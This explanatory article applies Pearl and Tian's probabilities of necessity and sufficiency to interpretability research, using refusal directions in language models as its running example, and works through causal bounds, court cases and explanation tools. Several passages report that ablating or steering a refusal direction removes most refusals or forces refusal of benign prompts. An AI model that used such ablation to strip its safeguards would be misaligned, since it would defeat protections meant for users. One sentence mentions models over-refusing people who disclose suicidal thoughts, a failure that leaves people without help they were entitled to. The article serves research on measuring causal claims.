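# Probability of necessity and sufficiency as a measure of what inside an AI model causes safety-relevant behaviour

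## Attributing a model's behaviour to a component

The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the share of cases in which an effect would occur if a suspected cause were present and would not occur if it were absent. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Jin Tian studied it alongside two related probabilities, one for necessity alone and one for sufficiency alone. Typical applications are in law and medicine, such as determining whether a drug caused a patient's illness. Researchers who study the insides of AI models ask a similar question when they alter one part of a language model, observe what the model does, and conclude that this part produces its refusals, its deception or some dangerous skill. The strength of this conclusion depends on what they altered and how they counted the results.

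### What there is to alter

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. In the transformer, the design behind most current chat models, each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, from which later layers read. Anyone with the model's weights can inspect all of this. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) contrasts neural networks with weather, brains and economies because researchers can measure and change the numbers inside a network with perfect precision.

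A model's activations are a list of numbers that are easy to read but hard to interpret. A single neuron, one entry in the list, often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers usually look for features instead. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that they take to stand for one concept. A direction is a fixed pattern across the whole list, and projecting the current activations onto it measures how strongly the feature is present. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. Below, "component" means any part of the internal state that a researcher can alter separately, whether a neuron, a direction or a feature.

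The best-known example is refusal. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and in 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction mediates this behaviour in several models. Researchers find the direction by running the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, averaging the activations over each set, and subtracting one average from the other. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, needed only 32 prompts of each kind. They also found the single-direction account incomplete, since eleven kinds of refusal gave eleven distinct directions, some close to perpendicular. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, studied a case where refusal can itself be the unsafe outcome, in which models refuse to engage with people who disclose suicidal thoughts.

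Another way to find features is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns the activation into a longer list of weights, mostly zeros, and its decoder uses them to rebuild the activation. Training penalises rebuilding errors and, in the standard version, a large total weight, which keeps most weights at zero. Researchers then read the texts on which a direction is most active and guess at a name for it, such as "harmful request". Many different dictionaries can rebuild the activations about equally well, so a good fit does not show that the model computes with these features.

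### Ablation, patching and steering

Suppose, then, that someone has found a feature and says it causes refusal. Three kinds of experiment can test this.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its value with zero, its average over ordinary text, or a value from an unrelated input. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that researchers generally regard zero as a poor choice unless it is the component's default value, as it is for features from a sparse autoencoder. For a direction *r* of length one, ablation usually means subtracting the part of the activation *x* that lies along *r*, which leaves *x* − (*x* · *r*)*r*.

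Activation patching replaces the component's value with its value from another run. In Mueller's grammatical example, a researcher runs the model on "The managers", saves one component's activation, then runs the model on "The manager" with the saved activation in place and checks whether it shifts from "is" towards "are". In the refusal case, the researcher would pair a harmful prompt with a nearly identical harmless one, copy the feature's value from the harmless run into the harmful one, and check whether the model still refuses. The effect on that prompt is the difference in some metric between the normal and patched outputs.

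Steering adds the direction, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activations. It can make a model refuse benign prompts as well as harmful ones. Joad and colleagues built a test set on which the unaltered models refused exactly half the harmful prompts and half the benign ones. When they steered Google's Gemma 2 along any of their eleven directions, it refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 93% of the benign ones.

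### Three reports of the same experiment

*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) reports that the smallest Llama model in the study refused 90 of 100 harmful prompts before ablation of 0.1% of the activations in one type of layer, and 34 afterwards.

A researcher could report simply that ablating these neurons stops refusal, which is short and roughly right but omits most of the result, namely how far refusals fell. In the same study, refusals fell from 87 to 2 in one Qwen model and from 90 to 58 in another, yet the researcher would probably describe all three models with the same sentence.

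A researcher could instead report an average effect, here a fall of 56 percentage points. Average effects can also be measured in finer units than refusals. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) measures the margin between the scores a model gives to first words that open a refusal ("Sorry", "Unfortunately") and those that open a compliant answer ("Sure", "Here"). Ablating the refusal direction at one layer of a speech model, Qwen2.5-Omni, moved that margin by 7.10 on average, while ablating random directions moved it by at most 0.02. The study then labels the layers whose effect reaches half of 7.10 as its "causal band", which converts average effects back into a yes-or-no classification.

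The report could instead be about individual cases, giving the share of previously refused prompts that the model now answers. Joad and colleagues publish this share. They took harmful prompts that each model had refused and ablated a direction built from a mixture of all eleven kinds of refusal. This flipped 87.1% of the refusals in Qwen, 81.1% in Gemma 2 and 69.5% in Llama 3. For the Llama experiment with 90 and 34 refusals, the published rates don't show whether the 34 prompts all come from the original 90 or include a few that the model used to answer.

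Patching results are often graded already, sometimes by dose. In *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), inserting certain words into a prompt raised refusal, and subtracting a refusal direction removed between 41% and 92% of that rise, depending on the model. Subtracting half as much always removed less. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as one minus the ratio of average performance after ablation to average performance before it, which comes to 0.62 for the Llama figures. The complaint that interpretability offers only yes-or-no answers would therefore be a weak reason to bring in PNS. A developer who wants to know how far the refusal rate would drop if an attacker stripped out a direction needs little more than the average effect. But that average may not show what share of the model's refusals depend on the direction, because that is a question about individual cases.

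### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and evidence from a lower level does not by itself answer a question from a higher one. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates each level using refusal as the example.

At the level of association, a researcher observes the model without intervening on it. They label prompts by whether the model refused and check whether the activations at some layer predict the label. If they do, refusal can be decoded from that layer. This doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because something earlier in the network could be causing both the activations and the refusal.

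Intervention means setting the activations to a chosen value and comparing refusal rates. A difference shows that changing these activations affects refusal under the conditions tested. It doesn't show whether they are *the* refusal mechanism, or whether the result would hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's training).

A counterfactual question concerns one run that has already happened. For example, if a model complied with a particular jailbreak, we can ask what change to its activations would have made it refuse. Pearl's method for answering such questions is to infer from the observed run everything that has to stay fixed, then make the change and work out the new result. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching supplies only the change and lacks the causal model that the other steps require. Others might reply that running the same network again on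 the same prompt holds everything else fixed anyway. This dispute matters a good deal for whether anyone can check a PNS value.

In this scheme, an average effect belongs to the level of intervention and a statement about individual cases belongs to the level of counterfactuals. "This feature causes refusal" could be either. It could mean that ablating the feature lowers the refusal rate, or that the refusals that did occur would not have occurred without it, and readers can easily take the second, stronger meaning. Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often this risk arises. In 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they found that about half (53.5%, or 47% on a more lenient reading of common phrases) used wording that allows a stronger causal reading than the method supports. The figure is rough, because language models did most of the labelling and agreed with one another only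 moderately. It also concerns only how the claims are worded, not whether the findings are correct.

### Four ways a prompt can respond

We assume for now that the model always gives the same output to the same input. For a given component, a given way of removing it and a yes-or-no outcome such as refusal, each prompt then has two potential outcomes, one with the component and one without it. There are four possible combinations: the model may refuse only with the component, always, never, or only without it.

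The first combination is the philosopher David Lewis's test for causal dependence, which Mueller quotes: the effect occurs with the cause but not without it. On the "always" prompts, a feature may contribute to the refusal even though a second feature could produce the same refusal, in which case ablating either one alone changes nothing. The "only without" prompts seem odd for refusal, but they could arise if, for example, ablation garbles an answer and the classifier counts the garbled text as a refusal.

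The table gives three invented mixtures of 100 prompts.

| Response type | With the component | Without it | Mixture A | Mixture B | Mixture C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only with it | refuses | answers | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| Always | refuses | refuses | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | answers | answers | 40 | 25 | 10 |
| Only without it | answers | refuses | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| **Refusals with the component** | | | 60 | 60 | 60 |
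| **Refusals without it** | | | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **Average effect (points)** | | | 30 | 30 | 30 |

In every column, the model refuses 60 prompts with the component and 30 without it, so a reader who saw only the two rates could not tell the mixtures apart. The "always" prompts add equally to both rates and cancel, so the average effect is the "only with" share minus the "only without" share. Moving the same number of prompts into each of these two groups leaves the difference unchanged, as long as there are prompts left to move.

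The mixtures have very different consequences for safety. An attacker who ablates the component in mixture A gets answers to 30 of the 60 prompts that the model used to refuse. In mixture C the same attack gets answers to all 60, and the 30 prompts that the model now refuses are ones it previously answered. Mixture C is hardly realistic for refusal, and if no prompt is of the "only without" type, the average effect equals the "only with" share. Whether that condition holds needs to be checked for each component.

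Some experiments already collect the data this check requires. Goel and colleagues generate responses to the same disclosures with and without the intervention and compare them using McNemar's test, which ignores cases that stayed the same and compares the number that changed in each direction. If outcomes are yes-or-no and the output has no randomness, the cases that changed in each direction are the "only with" and "only without" prompts. Which group a prompt belongs to depends on the intervention, though. A prompt that never triggers a refusal at a low steering strength may do so at a higher one.

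The result also depends on which prompts are included in the denominator. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes adding and subtracting a small Gemma model's refusal direction on questions it had either answered wrongly or declined to answer. Adding the direction at a high strength turned 87% of the wrong answers into refusals. When it was subtracted at strengths below the size of the activations, between 26 and 30 of the 30 existing refusals remained. The paper concludes that the intervention is causal in Gemma. The direction was usually sufficient to produce a new refusal, but subtracting it left most existing refusals in place. The strengths differed, so the two counts are not strictly comparable, but a single average over all the questions would have combined them into one figure.

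## The three probabilities and the Tian–Pearl bounds

The Gemma experiment counted the new refusals created, which concern sufficiency, and the existing refusals removed, which concern necessity. Pearl defined a separate probability for each in 1999. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, then worked out how much can be learned from data about these two probabilities and about the probability that a cause is both necessary and sufficient. The definitions apply to any cause that is either present or absent.

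### Definitions

Let X be a suspected cause and Y an effect. Lower-case *x* and *y* mean that the cause and the effect are present, and *x*′ and *y*′ mean that they are absent. For refusal, *x* could mean that a feature is active on a prompt and *y* that the model refuses. A subscript gives a hypothetical value of X, so y_x means that the effect would occur if the cause were present, and y′_x′ means that the effect would not occur if the cause were absent. Pearl's method represents the hypothetical by disconnecting X from whatever normally determines it and setting X to the chosen value.

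| Probability | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity (PN) | P(y′_x′ given x, y) | Among cases with both cause and effect, the share where the effect would not have occurred without the cause |
| Sufficiency (PS) | P(y_x given x′, y′) | Among cases with neither, the share where adding the cause would have produced the effect |
| Necessity and sufficiency (PNS) | P(y_x and y′_x′) | Among all cases, the share where the effect occurs with the cause and does not occur without it |

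A court needs PN, because the plaintiff has already taken the drug and fallen ill. PS suits a health official who wants to know what an exposure would do to people who are still healthy and unexposed. PNS is the share of "only with it" cases, which is 30%, 45% and 60% in the three invented mixtures of prompts above.

The three are linked by an identity:

PNS = P(x, y) · PN + P(x′, y′) · PS

The proof needs one rule, which Tian and Pearl call consistency: if the cause is in fact present, the outcome under "cause present" is simply the outcome that occurred, and likewise if it is absent. For a component of a model, this means that forcing a feature to the value it already has must change nothing. Now split the "only with it" cases by whether they have the cause:

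PNS = P(y_x and y′_x′, cause present) + P(y_x and y′_x′, cause absent)

When the cause is present, consistency lets us replace y_x with y, so the first term is P(x, y, y′_x′), which equals P(x, y) · PN by the definition of PN. When the cause is absent, we can likewise replace y′_x′ with y′, so the second term is P(x′, y′, y_x), which equals P(x′, y′) · PS.

Suppose a feature is active on 40 of 100 prompts. The model refuses 30 of those 40, and would have answered 24 of the 30 if the feature had been inactive, so PN is 24/30 = 0.8. Of the 60 prompts where the feature is inactive, the model answers 50, and would have refused 10 of the 50 if the feature had been active, so PS is 10/50 = 0.2. The identity gives a PNS of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.34, which matches the direct count of 24 + 10 prompts out of 100. A feature can therefore have a high PN and a modest PNS, or the reverse, depending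 on how often it is active.

### What frequencies leave open

An experiment that assigns the cause at random yields two numbers, the rate of the effect with the cause, P(y_x), and the rate without it, P(y_x′). Watching cases that nobody has interfered with yields the shares with cause and effect, with the cause alone, with the effect alone and with neither. None of these figures counts the "only with it" cases, because nobody sees the same patient both take a drug and not take it. A larger sample doesn't help, and neither does a better experiment. Deja (2026), in *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation*, describes the gap in statistical terms: an experiment fixes the two margins of the joint distribution of potential outcomes and leaves the dependence between them open. (The obstacle is smaller for a language model, which a researcher can run twice on one prompt, though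 randomly sampled output brings part of it back.)

The two experimental rates still confine PNS to a range. Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be the shares of cases that show the effect only with the cause, always, never, and only without the cause. Then:

a + b = P(y_x)

b + d = P(y_x′)

a + b + c + d = 1

As in the mixtures above, the difference between the two rates is a − d. Since *d* can't be negative, *a* is at least as large as this difference, and it is at least zero in any case. For the upper limit, *a* is part of a + b, so it can't exceed P(y_x). It is also part of a + c, the share of cases that would lack the effect without the cause, so it can't exceed P(y′_x′) either. Since *a* is PNS, this gives:

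max(0, P(y_x) − P(y_x′)) ≤ PNS ≤ min(P(y_x), P(y′_x′))

These limits are sharp, meaning that the two rates alone cannot narrow them. If *d* starts at the smallest value the rates allow and then increases, *a* must rise by the same amount, and *b* and *c* must fall by it, to keep both rates fixed. This can continue until *b* or *c* reaches zero, when *a* equals P(y_x) or P(y′_x′), respectively. With refusal rates of 60% and 30%, *a* can range from 0.30 to 0.60, and mixtures A and C above are at the two ends.

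When the cause raises the rate of the effect, the width of the range is the smaller of two numbers: the rate of the effect without the cause, and the share of cases that lack the effect despite the cause. An experiment therefore nearly determines PNS when the effect hardly ever occurs without the cause or nearly always occurs with it. Otherwise, the range can be too wide to be useful. Deja retells an example about a scarce vaccine, where PNS is the share of patients who would survive if vaccinated and die if not. Based on the trial alone, PNS is between 20% and 57% for older patients and between 10% and 55% for younger ones, so a health authority can't tell which group to vaccinate first. Adding records of people who chose for themselves whether to be vaccinated can narrow the ranges to 20–40% for older patients and 40–55% for younger ones, so the authority can put the younger patients first.

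### The eight-cell linear programme

Such records help because they show which cases end up with the cause when nobody assigns it. To use them, we track each case's response type and whether it has the cause when left alone. With four response types, this gives eight cells, which Tian and Pearl label with three digits each. The digits record whether the effect would occur with the cause, whether it would occur without it, and whether the case has the cause.

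| Response type | Case has the cause | Case lacks the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Only with it | p101 (effect seen) | p100 (no effect seen) |
| Always | p111 (effect seen) | p110 (effect seen) |
| Never | p001 (no effect seen) | p000 (no effect seen) |
| Only without it | p011 (no effect seen) | p010 (effect seen) |

Each *p* is an unknown share of the population. None can be negative, and together they add to 1. Observation fixes certain pairs of them:

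p111 + p101 = P(x, y)

p011 + p001 = P(x, y′)

p110 + p010 = P(x′, y)

An experiment fixes two larger sums:

p111 + p110 + p101 + p100 = P(y_x)

p111 + p110 + p011 + p010 = P(y_x′)

In this notation PNS is p101 + p100, PN is p101 / P(x, y), and PS is p100 / P(x′, y′). Finding the smallest and largest values of such a quantity under linear constraints is a linear programming problem. Alexander Balke had written a program that solves these problems symbolically, giving the answer as a formula. The bounds are sharp because the solution covers every population that could have produced the data.

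| Quantity | At least the largest of | At most the smallest of |
|---|---|---|
| PNS | 0; the average effect, P(y_x) − P(y_x′); the fall in the ordinary rate if every case lost the cause, P(y) − P(y_x′); the rise if every case had it, P(y_x) − P(y) | P(y_x); P(y′_x′); the share of cases with both cause and effect or neither, P(x, y) + P(x′, y′); the average effect plus the share with only one of the two, P(x, y′) + P(x′, y) |
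| PN | 0; [P(y) − P(y_x′)] / P(x, y) | 1; [P(y′_x′) − P(x′, y′)] / P(x, y) |
| PS | 0; [P(y_x) − P(y)] / P(x′, y′) | 1; [P(y_x) − P(x, y)] / P(x′, y′) |

The less obvious terms can be checked using the cells. P(y) − P(y_x′) equals p101 − p011, so it can't exceed p101, and dividing by P(x, y) gives the lower limit on PN. Similarly, P(y_x) − P(y) equals p100 − p010, which gives the lower limit on PS. An "only with it" case must have either both cause and effect or neither, so PNS can't exceed P(x, y) + P(x′, y′). PNS also equals the difference in rates plus the share of "only without it" cases. Those cases must have either the cause without the effect or the effect without the cause, so PNS can't exceed the difference in rates plus P(x, y′) + P(x′, y).

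Without further assumptions, neither observational nor experimental data alone can constrain PN or PS. Observational data alone limit PNS to at most P(x, y) + P(x′, y′), and experimental data alone limit it to the simple range derived above.

The benefit of combining observational and experimental data is clearest when a feature predicts a behaviour without driving it. Suppose a feature is active on 50 of 100 prompts, and the model refuses 45 of those and only 5 of the other 50. A researcher then forces the feature on for every prompt, and later off for every prompt, and the model refuses 50 prompts each time. The upper bound on PNS is 0.90 from the observational data alone and 0.50 from the experimental data alone. Combining them lowers it to 0.10, which is the sum of the difference between the two forced refusal rates (0), the share of prompts where the feature was active but the model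 didn't refuse (0.05), and the share where the feature was inactive but the model refused (0.05).

*Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) lists only three upper terms for PNS. It omits the one that binds in this example, and so would put the upper limit at 0.50. It also requires that there be no unmeasured confounding, a condition Tian and Pearl do not need. Under that condition the observational data would be useless here, because P(x, y) + P(x′, y′) becomes a weighted average of P(y_x) and P(y′_x′) and can't fall below the smaller of them. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) makes the general point that observational data help only when the treatment a case receives depends on its response type. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (Xie and Li, 2026) restates the PNS and PN bounds correctly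 and adds partial knowledge of the causal structure, or of subgroups, to the programme as extra constraints.

### What exogeneity and monotonicity buy

A cause is exogenous when the cases that have it and the cases that lack it would show the effect equally often if both groups had the cause, and equally often if both lacked it. Formally, P(y_x) = P(y | x) and P(y_x′) = P(y | x′), where P(y | x) is the rate of the effect among cases that have the cause. Random assignment produces exogeneity, and comparing the rates in experimental and observational data tests for it. A refusal feature in ordinary use would probably fail this test, because other features would also lead the model to refuse the harmful prompts that activate it.

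Where exogeneity holds, observation can stand in for an experiment, and either kind of data limits all three probabilities. The range for PNS is the simple one. Dividing both its ends by P(y | x) gives the range for PN, and dividing them by P(y′ | x′) gives the range for PS. With rates of 60% and 30%, PN lies between 0.5 and 1 and PS between 0.43 and 0.86. The lower limit on PN is usually written in terms of the relative risk, RR = P(y | x) / P(y | x′):

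PN ≥ 1 − 1/RR

A stronger version of the assumption requires the two potential outcomes to be jointly independent of whether the cause is present. We cannot test this version with any data. It leaves the ranges unchanged but implies that PN = PNS / P(y | x) and PS = PNS / P(y′ | x′).

Monotonicity is the assumption that the cause never prevents the effect. Epidemiologists call it "no prevention". It empties the "only without it" row of the table of cells, so *d* is zero and PNS is exactly P(y_x) − P(y_x′), the average effect, which an experiment can supply alone. PN and PS still need both kinds of data, and then equal the lower limits in the table of bounds:

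PN = [P(y) − P(y_x′)] / P(x, y)

PS = [P(y_x) − P(y)] / P(x′, y′)

Under both assumptions, PNS is P(y | x) − P(y | x′) and PN is exactly 1 − 1/RR. PS is PNS divided by 1 − P(y | x′), which psychologists call "causal power", a term from Cheng's theory of how people judge the strength of causes.

| Assumptions | Experiment or observation alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| Exogeneity and monotonicity | exactly 1 − 1/RR | exactly 1 − 1/RR |
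| Exogeneity only | a range starting at 1 − 1/RR | the same range |
| Monotonicity only | nothing | an exact value |
| Neither | nothing | a range |

Epidemiologists often report 1 − 1/RR as the "attributable fraction" of a disease. Tian and Pearl object to the name because the ratio is purely statistical. It measures attribution only if both assumptions hold, and the literature rarely states this condition.

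Data can refute monotonicity but not confirm it. If the cause never prevents the effect, the ordinary rate P(y) must lie between P(y_x′) and P(y_x), so a rate outside that interval rules the assumption out. Monotonicity can still fail when the rate is inside the interval. Mixtures B and C contain 15 and 30 prompts, respectively, that the model refuses only without the component, yet any ordinary refusal rate from 30% to 60% would fall within the interval.

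### "Relative risk above 2" in court

Civil courts in the United States ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. When the claim is that a drug or chemical made someone ill, this amounts to asking whether PN exceeds one half, and 1 − 1/RR exceeds one half exactly when the relative risk exceeds 2. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) reports that some courts have used this reasoning to let a case go to the jury when exposure more than doubles the incidence of the disease. The guide is a chapter in the third edition of a manual for judges. *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (Kagan, Kaye and colleagues, 2025) has since replaced that edition, with every chapter revised or rewritten.

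Without confounding, PN ≥ 1 − 1/RR, so a relative risk above 2 guarantees a PN above one half. But PN can still exceed one half when the relative risk is below 2. For example, if 30% of exposed people and 20% of unexposed people fall ill, the relative risk is 1.5 and PN could be anything from one third to 1. This is why Tian and Pearl call the courts' practice conservative.

Courts disagree about whether a relative risk of 2 is a requirement or a starting point, and a few have accepted less where the plaintiff has other evidence. Green and colleagues give the example of a disease for which genes account for half the background incidence. If a plaintiff can rule out the genetic cause, a relative risk above 1.5 might be enough. With the background risk set at 1, a relative risk of 1.5 means that exposure adds 0.5. Ruling out the genetic cause reduces the plaintiff's background risk to 0.5,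 so the exposure doubles it.

Green and colleagues also list the assumptions behind the doubling argument. One is monotonicity, which here means that the agent protects nobody in the study against the disease. If this assumption failed, PN would be higher than 1 − 1/RR, which would help the plaintiff. Similarly, if exposure brings forward an illness that would have come anyway, the relative risk understates how often it did so. Confounding is more dangerous because it can distort the relative risk in either direction. A mixed population is also more dangerous. Green and colleagues quote an example in which a relative risk of 1.5 comes from a fivefold risk in a tenth of people and a 1.1-fold risk in everyone else. Assuming monotonicity and no confounding, PN would be 0.80 for a plaintiff in the small group and 0.09 for one outside it, whereas the overall relative risk would give 0.33 for both.

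### The lawsuit over drug *x*

Tian and Pearl give an invented court case in which Mr. A took drug *x* to relieve a symptom and died, and a plaintiff sues the manufacturer. The manufacturer cites a trial in which the drug raised deaths only slightly, from 14 to 16 per 1,000. The plaintiff answers that the trial covered patients in general, who took whatever the researchers assigned, while Mr. A chose the drug and died. The plaintiff also presents data on patients who made their own choice.

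| | Trial: drug | Trial: no drug | Own choice: drug | Own choice: no drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 16 | 14 | 2 | 28 |
| Survivals | 984 | 986 | 998 | 972 |

The trial gives P(y_x) = 0.016 and P(y_x′) = 0.014. Among the 2,000 patients who chose for themselves, P(y) = 30/2000 = 0.015, P(x, y) = 2/2000 = 0.001 and P(x′, y′) = 972/2000 = 0.486. The lower limit on PN is then:

(0.015 − 0.014) / 0.001 = 1

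Since no probability can exceed 1, PN is exactly 1. Every patient who chose the drug and died would have lived without it, so the plaintiff wins. From the same figures, PNS is between 0.002 and 0.016, and PS is between 0.002 and 0.031.

Counting the deaths makes the result less strange. Non-users who died make up 28 of the 2,000 self-choosing patients, or 14 per 1,000. The trial's control group shows that 14 per 1,000 would die if nobody took the drug. The non-users' deaths account for all of these, so the patients who would die without the drug all chose, for whatever reason, not to take it. None of the drug's users would have died without it.

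Either study would mislead a court that relied on it alone. Applying 1 − 1/RR to the trial gives 0.125. In the observational data, users die less often than non-users (2 per 1,000 against 28), so the drug looks protective and the formula gives −13. Tian and Pearl show that, under monotonicity, adding [P(y | x′) − P(y_x′)] / P(x, y) corrects for confounding. Here this term is (0.028 − 0.014) / 0.001 = 14, which raises the estimate from −13 to 1. The correction is large because the divisor is small, so a bias of only 0.014 in the death rate shifts the estimate of PN by 14.

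That divisor also makes the example fragile. With 15 deaths per 1,000 in the control group instead of 14, the lower limit on PN would drop from 1 to 0. With 13, the two studies would contradict each other, because the death rate if nobody took the drug would be lower than the share of the population who were non-users and died. Real data would seldom fall so exactly on the boundary, and Tian and Pearl say that they contrived the numbers and that the certainty holds "barring sample errors".

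In a language model, the numerator, P(y) − P(y_x′), is the drop in the refusal rate when a researcher ablates a feature on every prompt. If the feature is active on very few prompts, that drop will be tiny even if every refusal that occurred while the feature was active depended on it. A small average effect is therefore compatible with a PN of 1.

Mr. B did not take the drug, survived, and now wonders whether to start. The death rate among users was 0.2% in the observational data and 1.6% in the trial, but neither figure gives his risk, because neither study tested the drug on people known to have survived without it. His risk is PS, which could be as high as a worrying 3.1%. Under monotonicity, the assumption that the drug never prevents a death, it is a negligible 0.2%. A trial that gave the drug to a random sample of surviving non-users would measure the risk directly.

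### Causes and outcomes with many values

Treatments and outcomes can take more than two values. For example, a steering vector can be applied at several strengths, and a model's reply can be a refusal, a partial answer or a full one. PNS extends naturally to the share of cases that would show outcome 1 under treatment 1, outcome 2 under treatment 2, and so on up to *k* treatments. Shu, Wang and Li (2025) gave closed-form bounds on this share in *Identification of Probabilities of Causation*. For each treatment *j*, let E_j be the experimental rate of outcome *j* under treatment *j*, O_j the observed share of cases that received treatment *j* and had outcome *j*, and T_j the observed share that received treatment *j*.

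| Limit | Terms |
|---|---|
| At least the largest of | 0; the sum of all E_j, minus (k − 1); for each treatment i, O_i plus the sum of (E_j + T_j − O_j) over the other listed treatments, minus (k − 1) |
| At most the smallest of | the sum of all O_j plus the share of cases that received an unlisted treatment; each E_j; for each group of m ≥ 2 listed treatments, the sum of (E_j − O_j) over the group, divided by (m − 1) |

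With two treatments and two outcomes, these terms reduce to the eight that Tian and Pearl gave for PNS.

Shu and colleagues illustrate the limits with three treatments for high blood pressure. In a trial, 77% of patients do well on treatment 1, 90% do poorly on treatment 2, and 74% have a moderate outcome on treatment 3. The trial alone shows only that at least 0.77 + 0.90 + 0.743 − 2, or about 41%, of patients fit all three descriptions at once. Adding records of 900 patients who chose their own treatment raises the lower limit to 50.9% and sets the upper limit at 58.8%. An older method, which builds the limits up recursively, put the lower limit at 42.8%, too low to show that most patients fit all three.

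Another of their examples contains a slip. It concerns the share of learners passing an exam without support who would still pass with light or moderate support but fail with intensive support. The lower bound on the joint probability is 0.0125. Dividing this by 0.363, the proportion of learners who pass unaided, gives 0.034, but the paper prints 0.344. The data therefore guarantee that at least 3% of these learners would be harmed, not a third.

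The 2025 paper proved that its limits are always valid, but checked their sharpness only for three or four values, by solving Balke's programme numerically. That check soon becomes impossible because, with *n* treatments and *n* outcomes, the programme has nⁿ · n unknowns, which is 81 for three values, 15,625 for five and 100 billion for ten. In October 2026 Shu and Li proved sharpness for any number of values. They first showed that a much smaller programme, with 2ᵏ · n unknowns for PNS, has the same answers. They then constructed a population that reaches the upper limit. The lower limit was harder, because pushing the required outcomes apart among patients on one treatment can force them to overlap among patients on another. To find the minimum, they recast the problem as one of flow through a network and used the classical theorem that the largest possible flow equals the capacity of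 the narrowest cut.

The same paper gives a single formula that covers the many-valued versions of PNS and PN, and related quantities. A shortcut from 2025 adapts the formulas to other questions by swapping outcome labels. The paper notes that, for questions that condition on the observed outcome, swapping can fail to give sharp bounds when more than one hypothetical outcome matches the observed one. The general formula is then needed.

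When variables have two values, monotonicity narrows the range for PNS to a single number, but Shu and colleagues note that its counterparts for more values typically do not.

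## Choosing a version of the measure from machine-learning explanation

Researchers who build tools for explaining machine-learning models use the words "necessity" and "sufficiency", and often the abbreviations PN, PS and PNS, for quantities that differ from Pearl's and from one another. Anyone scoring a component of a language model has to choose a definition first, because different definitions can give very different scores.

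The feature in the worked example above is active on 40 of 100 prompts, and the model refuses 30 of those 40 and 10 of the other 60. By Pearl's definitions, PN is 0.8, PS is 0.2 and PNS is 0.34. For the same prompts, one published alternative gives 0.75 for both necessity and sufficiency, and another gives a PNS of 0.63.

### Precision and recall

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, define the two words without counterfactuals. Their method, LENS, starts from a model, a distribution of inputs and a list of factors. A factor *c* is a yes-or-no test that each input passes or fails, such as "income above $50,000". For an outcome *y*:

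Sufficiency = P(y given c)

Necessity = P(c given y)

They liken these to precision and recall, two standard scores for a classifier. If someone predicted the model's output from the factor alone, sufficiency would be the share of their positive predictions that were right, and necessity would be the share of positive outcomes they predicted. The feature above scores 0.75 on both, because 30 of the 40 prompts that activate it end in refusal and 30 of the 40 refusals occur while it is active.

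A LENS user sets a threshold for sufficiency and ranks the factors by preference, usually simplest first. LENS keeps each factor that reaches the threshold, unless a preferred factor makes it redundant. It then reports the share of outcomes that the kept factors cover together. A higher threshold leaves fewer factors and lower coverage.

Neither formula requires an intervention, so a high score does not show that the factor causes anything. The feature described earlier, which predicted refusal without causing it, would score 0.9 for both necessity and sufficiency under LENS, although its PNS is at most 0.10.

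A researcher can include an intervention by drawing the inputs from an experiment and recording which runs had the component forced on. Sufficiency then becomes P(y_x), the refusal rate with the component forced on. Necessity becomes the share of all refusals that came from forced-on runs, so it depends on how many runs of each kind the researcher made. If the same model refuses in 60% of forced-on runs and 30% of the others, necessity is 0.67 with equal numbers of each and 0.86 with three times as many forced-on runs.

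Watson and colleagues object to the view that non-causal uses of "necessity" and "sufficiency" are mistaken, and for some purposes they are right. A developer who wants to use a feature to detect harmful requests needs to know its precision and recall, whether or not the feature causes the model's reply.

### Interventions outside the model

Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, keep Pearl's form. They named their system LEWIS, after the philosopher whose test for causal dependence appears above. It scores the attributes of people about whom an algorithm makes decisions, and it can restrict each score to a subgroup *k*:

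Necessity score = P(y′_x′ given x, y, k)

Sufficiency score = P(y_x given x′, y′, k)

Necessity and sufficiency score = P(y_x and y′_x′ given k)

If the subgroup is everyone, these scores are PN, PS and PNS. In their example of a lending algorithm, Irrfan received a loan, and his necessity score of 53% for credit history is the probability that the algorithm would have rejected him if his history had been worse. The algorithm rejected Maeve, and her sufficiency score of 28% for the purpose of the loan is the probability that it would have approved her if the purpose had been furniture.

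The intervention here changes the applicant's circumstances before the algorithm receives any data. Someone who had been employed for longer would probably also have more savings, and LEWIS uses a causal diagram to determine which attributes change together. It can therefore score attributes that the algorithm never receives. Galhotra and colleagues mention an online shop whose prices depended on how far customers lived from competitors' stores, which disadvantaged people on low incomes even though income was not an input.

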